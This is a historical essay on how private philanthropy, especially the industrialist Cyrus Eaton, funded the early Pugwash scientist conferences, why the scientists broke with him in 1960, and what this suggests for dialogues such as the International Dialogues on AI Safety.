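# Private philanthropy and scientist dialogues, from Pugwash to AI safety

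## What scientist dialogues cost and who can pay for them

A scientist dialogue is a series of private meetings in which scientists from rival countries discuss a danger they share, then pass the results to governments or the public. The best-known series, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, began in 1957 with meetings on nuclear weapons and continues today. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western AI scientists together since 2023. Participants do not negotiate for their governments, so often no ministry has a budget for the meetings. In the West, much of the money has come from rich individuals and foundations.

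The Pugwash conferences grew out of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a statement on the hydrogen bomb that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed it, and nine of the eleven held Nobel Prizes. They appealed to governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and to scientists to meet and discuss how to avert a nuclear war (Kraft and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, 2020). Such a meeting had only just become possible, because Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any relations while Stalin lived, according to Rotblat (2001), a physicist who signed the manifesto and later ran Pugwash as its secretary general. The signatories had no money for a conference, and two years passed before twenty-two scientists met in the Nova Scotian village of Pugwash, at the expense of the industrialist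 Cyrus Eaton.

Diplomats use a broader term, Track II, for unofficial talks between influential people from different states who do not negotiate for their governments. (Track I is official diplomacy.) Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) credits the American diplomat Joseph Montville with coining the term in the early 1980s, when Pugwash was already more than twenty years old. Many Track II talks have nothing to do with science. Retired generals might discuss a disputed border, for example. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in a private capacity or private participants come with something close to instructions from their governments. Soviet delegates to the early Pugwash conferences carried written instructions, so whether Pugwash counts as Track II or Track 1.5 depends partly on the delegation.

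### A meeting and its bill

Most of these meetings are small. Pugwash's 2003 history of itself, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, puts a typical workshop at 20 to 50 people and the annual conference at 150 to 250, with eight to twelve meetings of all kinds a year. Everyone attends as an individual. In the early decades, the Continuing Committee, a small international group of scientists that ran Pugwash, decided whom to invite. As Kraft and Sachse describe the annual conferences, delegates read the papers beforehand and spent three to five days in a good hotel, and nobody was to attribute a remark to its speaker outside the room. The organisers kept small rooms free for impromptu talks and arranged banquets, concerts and walks on the beach. The committee wanted these extras because delegates talked more freely there than around the table, even though they look like the first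 items to cut from a budget.

A meeting may lead to a public statement, a report to governments, or a conversation between a delegate and a minister he knows. Pugwash has used all three. In its first years it also mailed proceedings of several hundred pages to past participants and heads of government.

Travel costs kept people away from Pugwash conferences. Most scientists of the period could not afford a trip abroad. National Pugwash groups paid their members' fares, and the Continuing Committee added money when it could. According to a historical review quoted in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky 2019), Pugwash lost participants, especially from remote countries, because there was too little money for fares. The American delegates' tickets to the 1958 conference in Austria depended on donations. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) counts about a dozen donors, who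 gave a total of just $24,000.

Interpreters also cost money, although volunteers sometimes did the work. In Kraft and Sachse's edited volume, the historian Paul Rubinson notes that the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian émigré, often interpreted for the Soviet guests because no other American scientist there spoke Russian.

Typing was another cost. At the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in 1958, secretaries on loan from Eaton processed nearly 1,000 pages, working through the night so that delegates had a record of each day by the next morning. The organisers of a 1959 meeting at Baden, near Vienna, had no such help. Rotblat, who had organised more of these meetings than almost anyone, later judged Baden less effective than its predecessors, "probably because of the lack of proper organization", as Sachse reports. That is one man's impression, and the lack of secretaries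 may not explain the whole difference, since the Baden delegates were also quarrelling over the deadlocked test-ban talks in Geneva.

None of this was expensive by the standards of large philanthropy. In 1963 the leaders of the American Pugwash group estimated that they needed $50,000, about $410,000 in 2019 money. Most years they made do with roughly half. In 1964 they took in $21,000 and spent all but $500 of it. In October 1965 they had about $12,400 in hand, could count on another $5,000 from the Christopher Reynolds Foundation, and faced $26,450 in coming expenses, which left them some $9,000 short. These figures cover only the American group. The international organisation needed a central office in London but went without one for years because it could not be sure of paying for it. Even in 2003, with some 50 national groups, Pugwash had four small offices with three full-time employees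 in total, and its officers worked unpaid.

The office seems to be the hardest thing to fund because no particular group backs the person who spends the eleven months between conferences finding out who is willing to talk to whom. By contrast, the host country's group will usually raise the money for a conference held in its own city under its own name, and a delegate has a home group that wants him there. Pugwash asked each national group for an agreed annual sum towards the common work, but the groups were poor too.

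Grantmakers distinguish between project grants and core support. A project grant pays for one activity, such as a workshop in Geneva in May. Core support pays an organisation's general costs, including rent and salaries in months when nothing visible happens. A programme officer who recommends core support for a dialogue has to defend it to a board with little to show. Stephen Del Rosso directed the peace and security programme at Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has funded a good deal of such work. In an endorsement of Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, he wrote that Track II is "impervious to standard metrics of program evaluation". He still thought it important, but a funder without his experience could easily conclude otherwise.

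### Who pays, and what the payer does to credibility

Karnofsky doubted that eminent scientists with an influential conference series would have had much trouble raising $500,000 a year in 2019. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had paid for the review he was quoting and had an interest in finding cheap ways to reduce global risks. He may be right that more money is available now, but the sums were also modest in the 1960s, and there were plenty of rich people then. Much of the difficulty came from who the possible funders were and how others saw each of them.

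Governments can easily afford to fund a conference, and some have. Austrian public money made the 1958 conference possible. But a government that pays for a conference, or merely approves of it, tends to want a say in who attends. British officials at first regarded Pugwash as a communist front. After changing their minds, they backed the two conferences that Britain hosted in 1962, and according to Sachse the Foreign Office also tried to influence who sat in the British delegation and what they would say. The Foreign Office's interest was valuable, because a dialogue that no government listens to has little point, but it also put at risk the reputation for impartiality that made the scientists worth listening to.

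National academies of science run or sponsor several of the national Pugwash groups, and they give a dialogue scientific respectability, meeting space and administrative support. The independence they can offer varies by country. A Western academy is usually a self-governing society of scientists, whereas the Soviet Academy of Sciences followed the Communist Party's line.

Companies rarely appear as funders in this history, understandably. If a company makes the technology under discussion, critics will suspect it of paying for lenient treatment, or for rules that burden its competitors more than itself.

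An individual patron can decide quickly, without a board or an evaluation, but can lose interest just as quickly. The dialogue also soon takes on the patron's reputation. Foundations move more slowly and have reputations of their own to protect, which makes them timid when a cause attracts political attack. Kraft and Sachse, summarising Rubinson's research, report that American funders wary of being linked with Pugwash gave their money to less contentious causes. The suspicion that kept American government money away from Pugwash therefore deterred some private funders as well.

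One answer is to have many funders. The European Leadership Network, a London-based group that works on European security, lists nine current funders. Three are the foreign ministries of Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, and the rest are private bodies such as Carnegie Corporation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Past funders include NATO and a company, the Schneider Group. With nine funders, the network could survive losing one, but critics can also use its ties to any of them to discredit it. The list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether the nine contribute roughly equally or one provides most of the money.

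The word "foundation" covers several kinds of funder that behave differently. An endowed foundation lives on the returns from a large past gift. Its trustees and staff make the decisions, and the giver is often dead. Carnegie Corporation (a separate body from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which is a think tank) and the MacArthur Foundation are both endowed foundations. Such a funder does not run out of money, but its trustees can change its strategy. An operating foundation, such as the Kettering Foundation in Ohio, spends its income mainly on its own programmes. When it takes up a dialogue, its own staff may well convene the meetings, which makes it harder to distinguish the sponsor from the dialogue.

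A donor-advised fund lets a donor give money to a charity and later recommend where the charity should send it, though the charity legally owns the money. A regranting fund pools gifts from several donors and lets its staff choose the recipients. In both cases, the grant usually carries the fund's name, so outsiders may never learn whose money it was. The money may also pass through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers funds for a project that is not yet a charity itself. Some funders fit none of these descriptions neatly. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has a professional staff like an endowed foundation's, but most of its money comes from one living couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

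### State backing on one side, private money on the other

The two sides of a scientist dialogue rarely get support in the same way. In the Soviet bloc and in China, Kraft and Sachse write, the state chose Pugwash participants for their political reliability, briefed them before a conference and debriefed them afterwards. The Soviet case is the best documented. In *Party, Peers, Publicity*, Fabian Lüscher shows that the Soviet group worked under the Academy of Sciences, whose governing Presidium gave it directives. The directives for the 1958 meeting at Lac Beauport ran to twelve pages and included the points delegates should make in their opening statement. The Party leadership had approved the delegation to the first conference in 1957, which consisted of three scientists from the Academy and a translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko. Lüscher writes that Pavlichenko was watching the meeting for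 the KGB. A Russian account in Scientific Russia lists him by his Academy title, assistant chief scientific secretary.

This evidence concerns control, which is not quite the same as payment. In the Soviet Union, however, control strongly suggests payment, since there were no private fortunes to draw on and the Academy supplied the staff. Soviet scientists also offered to host the 1960 conference in Moscow and ran its secretariat. But those in control did not always pay. Eaton paid for the first conference's participants to fly in from ten countries, apparently including the Soviet participants.

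There is less evidence for China. It is fairly clear that the state chose the country's delegates during the Cold War. Today most of China's senior AI scientists work at public universities or state research institutes, so the state pays their salaries and influences their careers. That doesn't establish whether the state also pays for their flights and hotels when a Western non-profit organises the meeting, and the arrangement may vary between dialogues.

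Western scientists had to look for donors. Before the first conference, Rotblat and his colleagues wrote to wealthy people in various countries and received small contributions and refusals. Western governments could help, as the Austrian money of 1958 shows, but the leading American Pugwash scientists were outsiders in Washington. Officials there distrusted them, and they raised what they could privately.

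Soviet scientists could say less than their Western colleagues but found it easier to reach the people who made decisions, which the political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls a "paradox of state strength." At Lac Beauport, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested a small unofficial meeting of American and Soviet scientists on disarmament. The head of the Soviet delegation, Aleksandr Topchiev, put the idea to Khrushchev that June, and the Party leadership approved it the same month, though the meeting did not take place that year. American participants could speak more freely, but most of them struggled to reach their own government. Jerome Wiesner, who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, was an exception. Rubinson records that after Lac Beauport, Wiesner told the committee and the president that a test ban would not endanger American security.

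### Three tests

A sponsor is whoever pays for a dialogue or provides its venue or staff. Three tests make it possible to compare sponsors as different as a steel magnate and a regranting fund. A dialogue has independence if the scientists, not the sponsor, decide the agenda, the participants and the public statements. It has continuity if it keeps meeting after a sponsor leaves or relations between the states worsen. It avoids perceived partisanship if outsiders do not believe it serves a party, a government or the sponsor's own cause, whether or not it does.

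The Soviet half of Pugwash did not meet the strict definition of independence from the beginning, because the Party approved its delegates. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a sponsor controlled the joint body, which for Pugwash was the Continuing Committee.

A dialogue can pass some of these tests while failing others, as an invented example shows. Virologists from two hostile countries meet every year to discuss laboratory accidents. A mining heiress pays for everything under a contract that leaves the guest list, the agenda and the final statement to a committee of virologists, and she keeps to it. Then she runs for parliament promising friendship with the other country, and newspapers begin to write about "her" virologists. The dialogue is still independent, but it now looks partisan. She loses the election and stops paying. The national academy takes over the funding in time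 for the next annual meeting, so the dialogue passes the test of continuity. The newspapers lose interest and stop complaining, but the academy's president asks to approve the guest list from now on. The committee agrees because it has no other funder, and the dialogue loses its independence.

Newspapers can overestimate or underestimate a sponsor's interference because they judge from outside the dialogue. Knowing whether a sponsor interferes requires the minutes, the correspondence and the grant agreement, and a dialogue that promises its members confidentiality will not publish most of those while it is running. The sponsor's name and opinions are usually much easier to find.

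## Cyrus Eaton pays for the first Pugwash conferences, 1955–1959

On 13 July 1955, four days after Russell read out the manifesto, Cyrus Eaton wrote to him from Ohio. In the letter, which Rotblat quotes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), Eaton praised the statement and asked whether he could help by "anonymously financing a meeting of the scientists in your group at Pugwash, Nova Scotia". He said he had a comfortable house there by the sea, which he had set aside for scholarly groups. According to BRACERS (1996), McMaster University's catalogue of Russell's correspondence, Eaton wrote the same day to the American chemist Harold Urey, who had not signed the manifesto, and suggested Pugwash to him too.

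Accounts differ on how firmly Eaton insisted on Pugwash as the venue. In Sachse's version he made it a condition, and Russell's circle in London found this as unacceptable as a similar offer from Aristotle Onassis, the Greek shipping magnate, who would pay if the scientists met in Monte Carlo. They hoped for donors who attached no conditions. Rotblat remembered no such objection to Eaton's offer. He wrote that nobody took it very seriously at first because they already had plans for India. In Russell's autobiography, as excerpted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Eaton offers money first and only later confirms the offer on condition that the meeting be at Pugwash. In the 1955 letter, as Rotblat quotes it, Eaton names the village but does not threaten to withdraw the money if the scientists prefer somewhere else. In 1958, after Pugwash had hosted the first meeting, Eaton paid for a conference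 in Quebec and contributed to one in Austria, so by then he did not always insist on the village.

The Indian plan looked much better. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru wanted the conference in New Delhi and offered hospitality. This offer was also tied to a place, but one the organisers wanted. Rotblat gives the intended date as December 1956, with invitations already sent, while Sachse gives January 1957, straight after the Indian Science Congress. Russell cancelled the meeting after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising in the autumn of 1956. When he and his colleagues resumed planning, India's support was no longer available, so they cabled Eaton to ask whether his offer still stood. He replied at once that it did.

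Rotblat met two fellow physicists, Cecil Powell and Eric Burhop, to discuss Eaton's offer. In a letter of 9 January 1957, which McMaster University reproduces in *There Are Many Advantages in Holding the Meeting in Canada*, he advised Russell to accept. But the three of them were "a little bit worried" about Eaton's ideas for publicity, and were drafting a letter asking him to leave all such matters to the delegates. Sachse writes that Russell and Rotblat also insisted on keeping the conference strictly separate from Eaton's other activities. The scientists had set these conditions by the time the two sides agreed, but they were not in a strong position to enforce them, because their appeals to wealthy people had brought in little and the other hosts were no longer available.

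### What Eaton wanted

Eaton (1883–1979) grew up near Pugwash in a devout family and went to McMaster University intending to become a Baptist minister. Summer jobs with John D. Rockefeller in Cleveland turned him towards business. According to the biography published by Thinkers' Lodge, the historic site now in his house, he was a millionaire by 1910 and an American citizen by 1913. He lost his utilities empire in the Depression and then made a second, larger fortune in iron ore, railways and steel.

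Eaton's interest in Russia was almost as old as his business career. While caddying for Rockefeller's golf partners, he heard William Rainey Harper, the founding president of the University of Chicago, enthuse about Russia's farmland and minerals. Harper's son Samuel, a specialist on Russia, became a lifelong friend, and Sachse credits Samuel with Eaton's very favourable view of the country. In 1955 the State Department asked Eaton to receive two Soviet delegations, one of farm officials and one of journalists. He showed the farm officials his Shorthorn cattle and told the journalists about a "Haven for Minds" where thinkers from many countries could talk. One of the journalists, Boris Polevoy, wrote in March 1956 that he was extremely interested in the idea. The Soviets therefore had some reason to think of Pugwash as friendly more than a year before their scientists went there.

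Eaton had bought the house in 1929, when the village was poor and partly destroyed by fire. His sister ran it as a summer inn, which lost money. In December 1954, on his seventy-first birthday, he announced that he would turn it into a retreat for intellectuals, later known as Thinkers' Lodge. He may have had a similar idea as early as 1929, when he helped found the Pugwash Park Commission to look after the waterfront and the lodge. The commission's purposes included maintaining places where "educators, scientists and scholars can meet". He was organising the first large gathering when he read about Russell's manifesto.

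That gathering took place in August 1955. University presidents and professors from Canada, the United States and Britain, along with the biologist Julian Huxley, discussed subjects from nuclear energy to Byzantine architecture. They gave Eaton a scroll thanking him for bringing together "men of action and men of thought". The next summer he chose a harder subject, the Middle East, and invited eleven guests, among them an Israeli academic, a Soviet metallurgist, a Chinese law scholar and Heinrich Brüning, who had been chancellor of Germany before Hitler. They met just after Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal. After three days of quarrelling, Eaton called off the next day's sessions and took everyone out on the river. The moderator, a dean at McGill University, said afterwards that none of them could talk about the region in quite the same way as before. A few months later the Suez crisis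 helped to prevent the New Delhi conference, and the scientists came to Pugwash instead.

Eaton was a self-described capitalist, but he also gave money to the American Humanist Association and believed that educated people of all kinds should have a say about the bomb. He saw the scientists' conference as one of a series, and two groups of college presidents and deans used the lodge that same summer. He also tried to draw humanists into the scientists' project. Shortly before a London congress of the International Humanist and Ethical Union in late July 1957, he wrote to one of its officers, H. J. Blackham, to promote an international conference of humanists, an idea from the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission that Eaton called "inspired". The congress adopted a resolution for a broader conference that would include political and social thinkers. In October, Blackham asked Russell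 whether the Pugwash scientists would issue the call, because it would carry special force coming from them.

According to BRACERS, Blackham was writing on behalf of Hermann Muller, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had signed the manifesto and attended the first conference. So at least one of the scientists shared Eaton's wish for a wider circle. Russell answered that he, Rotblat and Powell should agree on a reply. The scientists' leaders decided to keep their meetings to themselves and proposed that each side send a few delegates to the other's next conference. Eaton kept trying, and in January 1958 he suggested to Rotblat a committee of sponsors made up of Canadian businessmen, financiers and journalists.

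There were reasonable arguments both for inviting a wider group and for limiting the conferences to scientists. Nuclear war concerned everyone, and physicists had no special insight into the politics of Germany or the Middle East. But physicists from Moscow and Chicago could discuss fallout in the same terms and had often read each other's papers. Philosophers, bankers and editors would have lacked that common ground, and the mixed group at Eaton's own Middle Eastern meeting had quickly begun to quarrel.

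### Five conferences

For the first conference, in July 1957, Eaton flew the delegates in and fed and housed them. Anne Jones, who married him soon afterwards, was the hostess. Anne Eaton (1957) described the conference in a letter to her father. Some guests, including the four Soviets, slept in private railway cars parked beside the village station. Local women in white uniforms served meals in a converted lobster factory, supervised by a major-domo on loan from the Canadian National Railway. The scientists met in the Masonic Hall, where they sat on kitchen chairs from all over Pugwash and wrote equations on a nursery-school blackboard bordered with birds and flowers. On the first evening Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, pushed her wheelchair at alarming speed and was her partner at croquet.

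Eaton gave an opening address but had little control over the substance. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had drawn up the agenda by 1955, before Eaton was involved. Russell and several other signatories sent the invitations. The Soviet Academy chose its own delegates, and Powell chaired the sessions that produced the final statement. So apart from the Soviet delegation, the conference was independent.

The anonymity that Eaton had offered lasted at most until the conference ended. The *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada, July 1957* (1957), released on 11 July, thanked him by name for his "generous hospitality". The same week Alfred Kohlberg, a leading American supporter of Chiang Kai-shek, wrote to newspaper editors about a gathering "called by Bertrand Russell and paid for by Cyrus Eaton", and accused both men of serving Peking. Eaton forwarded the letter to Russell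 with a remark about Kohlberg's business dealings. In August his office sent Russell a packet of press clippings, including some from *Life*, *Time* and the *Toronto Daily Star*.

The scientists needed Eaton again almost immediately. In November 1957, while they were setting a date for the Continuing Committee's first meeting, Rotblat suggested inviting him because the next conference might also be at Pugwash. Russell replied, according to BRACERS, that it would be "obviously necessary to suit Mr. Eaton's convenience". He was referring only to dates in December, but a committee with several possible funders would be unlikely to arrange its calendar around one of them.

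Eaton also paid for the second conference. Pugwash is bleak in March, so the scientists met at Lac Beauport, a ski resort near Quebec City. Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020) gives the dates as 31 March to 11 April 1958.

The third conference, in Kitzbühel and Vienna that September, was much bigger, with seventy participants from twenty countries. The physicist Hans Thirring, who had good connections among Austria's Social Democrats, was instrumental in getting the public money that made it possible. In *Pugwash and Austria*, Broda (1980), one of the Austrian hosts, also mentions support from the Körner Foundation and calls the government's help "indispensable", but he is describing two decades of the Austrian group's work and does not break down the support by year.

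The Austrian money did not cover the Americans' travel, so donors gave $24,000 for their tickets, including $10,000 from Eaton. Sachse says in a footnote that gifts ranged from $100 to $5,000, so Eaton probably paid in instalments, or the range leaves him out. His staff also ran the back office in Kitzbühel at his expense. When the conference moved to Vienna, he insisted on giving one of the closing public speeches in the ceremonial hall of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, where the other speakers included the federal president, Russell and Topchiev.

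After the Vienna conference, the organisers tried hard to hold one without Eaton. A smaller group met at Baden, near Vienna, in the summer of 1959, without his money or his secretaries. It is not clear who covered the costs, but Broda lists Baden among the conferences that Austria hosted, which suggests some public money. Rotblat pointed to the poor organisation and to a misunderstanding behind the heated arguments about the test-ban negotiations. Neither the Americans nor the Soviets understood how the other country handled reports of official talks. Sachse believes that Eaton's office had helped to prevent such misunderstandings at other conferences. Its transcripts may have helped, since delegates could read by breakfast exactly what their opponents had said the day before, but delegates could not have used them to judge whether to believe an opponent's account of the Geneva negotiations.

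A few weeks later, in August 1959, the scientists were back in Pugwash for their fifth conference, on biological and chemical weapons. The Eatons took care of everything, and Sachse reads the return as a sign of how short of money the organisation was. Eaton's effect is hard to isolate by comparing this conference with the earlier meeting held without him, because the subject also changed, and in 1959 the two governments disagreed less bitterly about germ warfare than about the test ban.

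### How many did he pay for?

Sources differ on how much Eaton contributed. Sachse says he alone financed the first two conferences. She also reports that three American members of the Continuing Committee, in a 1960 public letter disowning him, stated that he had funded three conferences in Canada and much of the Austrian one. Some accounts say he financed the first three in full, which would mean Pugwash, Lac Beauport and Austria.

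The last version is almost certainly wrong, because Austrian public money and American donors also helped pay for the conferences. It may have originated with the Continuing Committee. In a circular to scientists, Russell (1959) mentioned three conferences and then credited Eaton with the financial support that had "made the first Conferences possible". A reader could easily take that to mean all three. The other two versions are compatible if the third Canadian conference is the fifth in the series, held in August 1959. Sachse does not list that conference among those Eaton solely financed, but she writes that he and his wife took care of everything, just as at the first. The best estimate is that, of the five conferences, Eaton paid most of the cost of the three held in Canada and part of the cost of a fourth.

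Eaton may not have paid the full cost of even the first conference. In their 1957 statement, the scientists also thanked "Mr. Y. Shimonaka and others" for "valuable assistance". They did not say whether this was money, and if it was, it may have gone toward the three Japanese delegates' fares. The railway also lent a major-domo, a small gift in kind. These contributions don't change the picture much, but calling Eaton the "sole" funder may overstate his role.

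### Betty Royon's office

Much of Eaton's support was staff work that never appeared as a donation. His personal assistant, Betty Royon, ran the conference secretariat with staff from his Cleveland office. Patricia Lindop, a young British radiobiologist, helped her in 1958 and 1959. They typed papers that delegates had finished at the last minute and produced the overnight record at Lac Beauport. Royon's office compiled and posted the proceedings after each conference.

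The largest job was a questionnaire, which Royon's office sent to 35,000 scientists around the world. After the Vienna meeting, the Continuing Committee wanted to know whether scientists at large supported the Vienna Declaration, the statement of principles the delegates had adopted there, and what sort of meetings they thought most urgent. The choices ranged from large open meetings to small private conferences and national groups. The mailing must have been later than 1958, the date Sachse gives, because Russell's covering letter is dated March 1959. The replies went to Rotblat in London rather than to Cleveland, which left the scientists in control of the results.

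Rotblat and Rabinowitch had tried a survey of their own after the first conference. They polled scientists in the United States and Britain, and Rotblat admitted that the sample was small. The difference in scale gives a fair idea of how much Royon's office helped an organisation that had no office of its own. No estimate of that help's cost in dollars seems to exist, so any total for Eaton's giving based on cash alone will be too low. The help was also hard to replace. Another donor could have paid for the Baden conference, but it would have taken months to assemble a staff who knew the delegates and could read physicists' handwriting late at night.

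Unlike cash, this arrangement risked making Pugwash look dependent on Eaton. Royon worked for him, and her staff prepared the volumes that presented Pugwash to governments. Nothing suggests that she altered what the scientists had said, but some readers must have doubted that the conference was independent when its record came from the office of the man who had paid for it.

### Whose method was it?

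By the 1960s people called the conferences' mix of private sessions and sociable leisure the "Pugwash method". The scientists arguably got much of it from Eaton. His guests in 1955 and 1956 had already met behind closed doors, in a personal capacity, bringing their spouses and dividing the day between discussion and croquet, boating or fishing. Russell later cited Eaton's experience with such meetings as one reason for accepting his offer. According to *Leo Szilard*, a reminiscence in the magazine *The Scientist*, Szilard found the informal conversations at Pugwash "more revealing than the public sessions", because a man could answer with a frown or a smile without saying anything. He had expected the Russians to recite their government's position, which would have forced the Americans to recite theirs.

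Rotblat credited the success of the first conference to the participants' shared scientific training rather than to the setting. He had expected the meeting to break up in disagreement. The participants, he wrote, were scientists of international repute, trained to look at a problem without prejudice, and about 70 per cent were physicists who knew one another personally or from their publications. He was describing his own profession, but the evidence partly supports him. Eaton's guests in 1956 stayed in the same house by the sea and quarrelled for three days. The Baden conference was also small and intimate, yet it disappointed Rotblat.

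So the setting was not enough by itself, but it seems to have helped people who already had something in common to speak more frankly than they would have at an ordinary congress. Eaton deserves credit for providing it. He made the meetings residential and sociable, and the scientists kept them that way when they met elsewhere and other people paid. He didn't invent privacy or the rule that delegates represented only themselves, which were almost unavoidable if Soviet and American scientists were to talk about the bomb at all. Eaton kept inviting thinkers to the lodge every summer until 1961. In August 1958 he mailed his friends a "Pugwash Statement" from one of these gatherings, an Anglo-American conference on the humanities, which BRACERS (2014) dates to five weeks before the scientists adopted their own declaration in Vienna. Newspapers called both kinds of meeting Pugwash conferences,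 and Eaton did nothing to correct them.

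## Why the scientists broke with Eaton in 1960

Eaton and the scientists held separate conferences under one name, so whatever Eaton said about the Soviet Union reflected on the scientists too. From the autumn of 1957 he said a lot about it, and on 8 November the *New York Herald Tribune* published his article "Let's Meet the Soviets Half-Way". A week later Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American in Pugwash and editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained to Rotblat about Eaton's "drum beating" in the press. According to Sachse, Rabinowitch sent more complaints in 1958 and 1959.

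### Eaton on television

On 4 May 1958 the journalist Mike Wallace interviewed Eaton in prime time on ABC. Eaton began with the scientists' conferences, which he took as proof that people of different philosophies could reach an understanding. He then argued that communism was here to stay, and that Russians who saw more of America would come to want its houses, food and cars. Later he accused the FBI and other agencies of "snooping", and said that American surveillance was more extensive than Hitler's, including the Gestapo, had ever been.

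Francis Walter, chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, announced that he would subpoena Eaton, who looked forward to it. After a month without a subpoena, Eaton went to Washington and argued at length with Walter in a congressman's office, but the subpoena never came. The conservative radio commentator Fulton Lewis Jr. discussed the affair on air on 12 June. The CIA kept a copy of his *Transcript of Broadcast* (1958), in which he mocks Eaton for thinking Americans were unfair to "the poor Russians".

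Most North American newspapers took Eaton's side on free speech, though not on Russia. On 29 May, according to BRACERS, he sent Russell an article and a cartoon to show how much support he had. He also wanted help for Hans Thirring, whom he believed American agencies were falsely describing as a Soviet agent. Russell replied on 4 June. According to the BRACERS summary, he agreed with Eaton about the FBI but declined to make a public statement. He had attacked the FBI himself about three years earlier, and the hostile response had persuaded him that criticism from foreigners did no good.

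### Khrushchev's American friend

Eaton used the proceedings of the Lac Beauport conference as an occasion to write to Khrushchev, who replied at the end of May 1958, praising the scientists' initiative and Eaton's part in it. Within days Eaton issued a statement that called the letter "full evidence that Russia wants to meet us half way" and described the conference, although the Continuing Committee had decided not to publish any documents.

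In September Khrushchev invited the Eatons to Moscow, and *Pravda* ran a front-page article by Eaton proposing that President Eisenhower visit the Soviet Union for three days. The couple went straight from there to the Pugwash conference in Kitzbühel. Sachse writes that their trip attracted more attention in the United States than the conference did. Critics accused Eaton of breaking the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids private citizens to deal with foreign governments to defeat American policy. The government seems not to have considered him much of a security risk, since it had just begun building a secret nuclear bunker under a hotel that his railway owned.

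By January 1959 Eaton had a twelve-point political programme, which he gave to *The Nation*. He wanted Eisenhower to dismiss his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to recognise Communist China and to sign a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union.

Eaton had often mentioned the scientists, but until September 1959 he spoke only for himself. That month, just after Khrushchev called for universal disarmament at the United Nations, Eaton asked the scientists to speak too. He telegraphed Russell to suggest the "immediate issuance of a statement endorsing the Khrushchev proposals". He also sent the telegram to the other members of the committee and asked them to give Russell their views.

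Rabinowitch wrote back that Pugwash could bring together scientists from both sides only if it practised "self-restraint in public statements". In a letter to Russell, copied to Eaton, he added that immediate disarmament was unrealistic, and that disarmament would become possible only after the sort of cooperation Pugwash was trying to build. The exchange is in *Pugwash Scientists' Conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the Clash of Internationalisms, 1954–1961*, a history based partly on Eaton's papers. Rabinowitch was surely right about the telegram. If a committee with Soviet members had endorsed the Soviet premier's plan at an American millionaire's request, it would have confirmed what the committee's enemies already said about it. But his preference for small steps was not neutral either, because most American policymakers shared it.

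### The spring of 1960

On 3 May 1960 the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Eaton would receive the Lenin Peace Prize. Two weeks later the summit of the four nuclear powers in Paris collapsed, after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane and Eisenhower refused to apologise for the flight. Khrushchev insulted Eisenhower at a press conference on 18 May. The next day the Eatons landed at Orly airport, where Khrushchev was waiting for them on a red carpet. He gave Anne Eaton a bouquet and chatted with his "two old friends" in front of the cameras for twenty minutes before flying to East Berlin.

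Eaton accepted the prize in the village of Pugwash on 1 July, before about 5,000 people. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Soviet member of the Continuing Committee, came from Moscow to speak. Eaton referred to more than twenty conferences held under the Pugwash name, only five of which were the scientists'. He was partly responsible for the confusion between his conferences and theirs, but now a member of the scientists' own committee had appeared with him as he spread it. Russell had been warier in a similar situation. According to BRACERS, he felt that he would lose his reputation for impartiality if he received an award from the World Council of Peace, which people regarded as pro-communist.

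### Three complaints

By the summer of 1960 the scientists were complaining that Eaton pressed his policies on them, that people took him for the founder of Pugwash, and that his name put off officials and other donors. They usually made these complaints together, but some are stronger than others.

Edith Russell, Bertrand Russell's wife, objected to Eaton being called the founder of the Pugwash movement. She had read that description in the introduction that Eaton's assistant, Betty Royon, wrote for the proceedings of the fourth conference. In a draft of 10 May, listed in BRACERS, she called herself "perfectly outraged". In the letter she sent to Rotblat, she explained how the first conference had come about and asked for the facts to be made public. According to BRACERS, several participants who had visited her husband seemed to think that Eaton had started the movement.

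Eaton had a particularly weak claim to the fourth conference, at Baden, because the committee had deliberately done without his money. But the scientists had helped create the impression she objected to by choosing to keep the name Pugwash after they left the village. In the circular of March 1959, Russell himself told scientists everywhere that Pugwash was "the birthplace of Mr. Cyrus Eaton". And Eaton had in fact founded a series of Pugwash conferences two years before theirs.

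The complaint about policy rested on the telegram and on the many statements, by himself and by Soviet politicians, that Eaton sent to the committee. He was lobbying, but by the test of independence the scientists had kept control. Nothing suggests that he made his money conditional on their answer, and he seems to have gone on behaving as their friend after they refused.

The complaint about other donors and officials was the most serious in practice. The Ford Foundation had refused a grant a few months before, and committee members believed that Eaton's statements made it harder to raise money from American foundations. They were also having trouble recruiting participants, and a conference planned for Moscow in April was postponed because too few Americans with good connections in government had accepted. Eaton's reputation was only one reason, as that summer's meetings would show, but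 the Americans expected him to make recruiting harder.

The timing also suggests that this last complaint contributed most to the break. Eaton had been mixing up the two series since 1957, and the telegram was by then nine months old, but in 1960 the scientists had to persuade well-connected Americans to travel to Moscow during a presidential campaign.

### "Exaggerating the importance of the matter"

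The Continuing Committee met in London from 21 to 23 June 1960. Eaton was one item on the agenda, but he came up throughout the three days. Russell remarked that Eaton was interested only in Cyrus Eaton. Rotblat thought it was time to weaken the committee's relationship with Eaton.

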